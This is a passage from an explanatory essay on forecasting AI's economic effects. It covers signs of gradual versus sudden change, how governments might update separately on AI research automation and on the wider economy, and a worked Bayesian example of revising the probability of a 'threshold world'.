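The work left to people is also evidence of whether change will be gradual or sudden. If people keep finding new ways to add value as AI takes over old tasks, the change should be gradual. If they spend a growing share of their time on one remaining step, such as review, and AI is getting better at that step, a jump is more likely. Naam's figures, which show AI doing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, could fit either picture. The gap may exist because real work contains many separate obstacles,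 which companies would overcome one at a time, or because one general weakness, such as poor reliability, holds everything back. Tests that record why agents fail would help distinguish these explanations.

Outside AI companies, the best evidence for either picture is whether employers reorganise work around partly capable AI systems. If they do, and output per worker rises in those firms first, the economic effects should be gradual. If most employers wait for more capable systems, the same progress in AI could produce a jump in those effects.

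A government should update its beliefs about AI research separately from its beliefs about the wider economy. Tadepalli stresses that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on whether automated researchers could quickly produce AI that matches experts in every field. Progress in other fields might depend on data that take a long time to collect. After reading the report, a government could reasonably tighten its rules for AI companies without changing its plans for unemployment benefits.

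Forecasters can guard against explaining away surprises by saying in advance what evidence would change their estimates. In the comments on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one of the forecasters named a time horizon clearly growing faster than exponentially, which would bring the dates much closer, and a solid trend in uplift studies. At each review, a government could write down which results would change its own estimate and by how much.

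Suppose officials begin with a 20% chance of a threshold world. They then observe something three times as likely in that world as in a gradual one, such as uplift that jumps after staying flat through several models. The odds of a threshold world rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a 43% chance. The officials in the earlier example should take precautions that cost 5 at either probability, but those that cost 50 only at the higher one.
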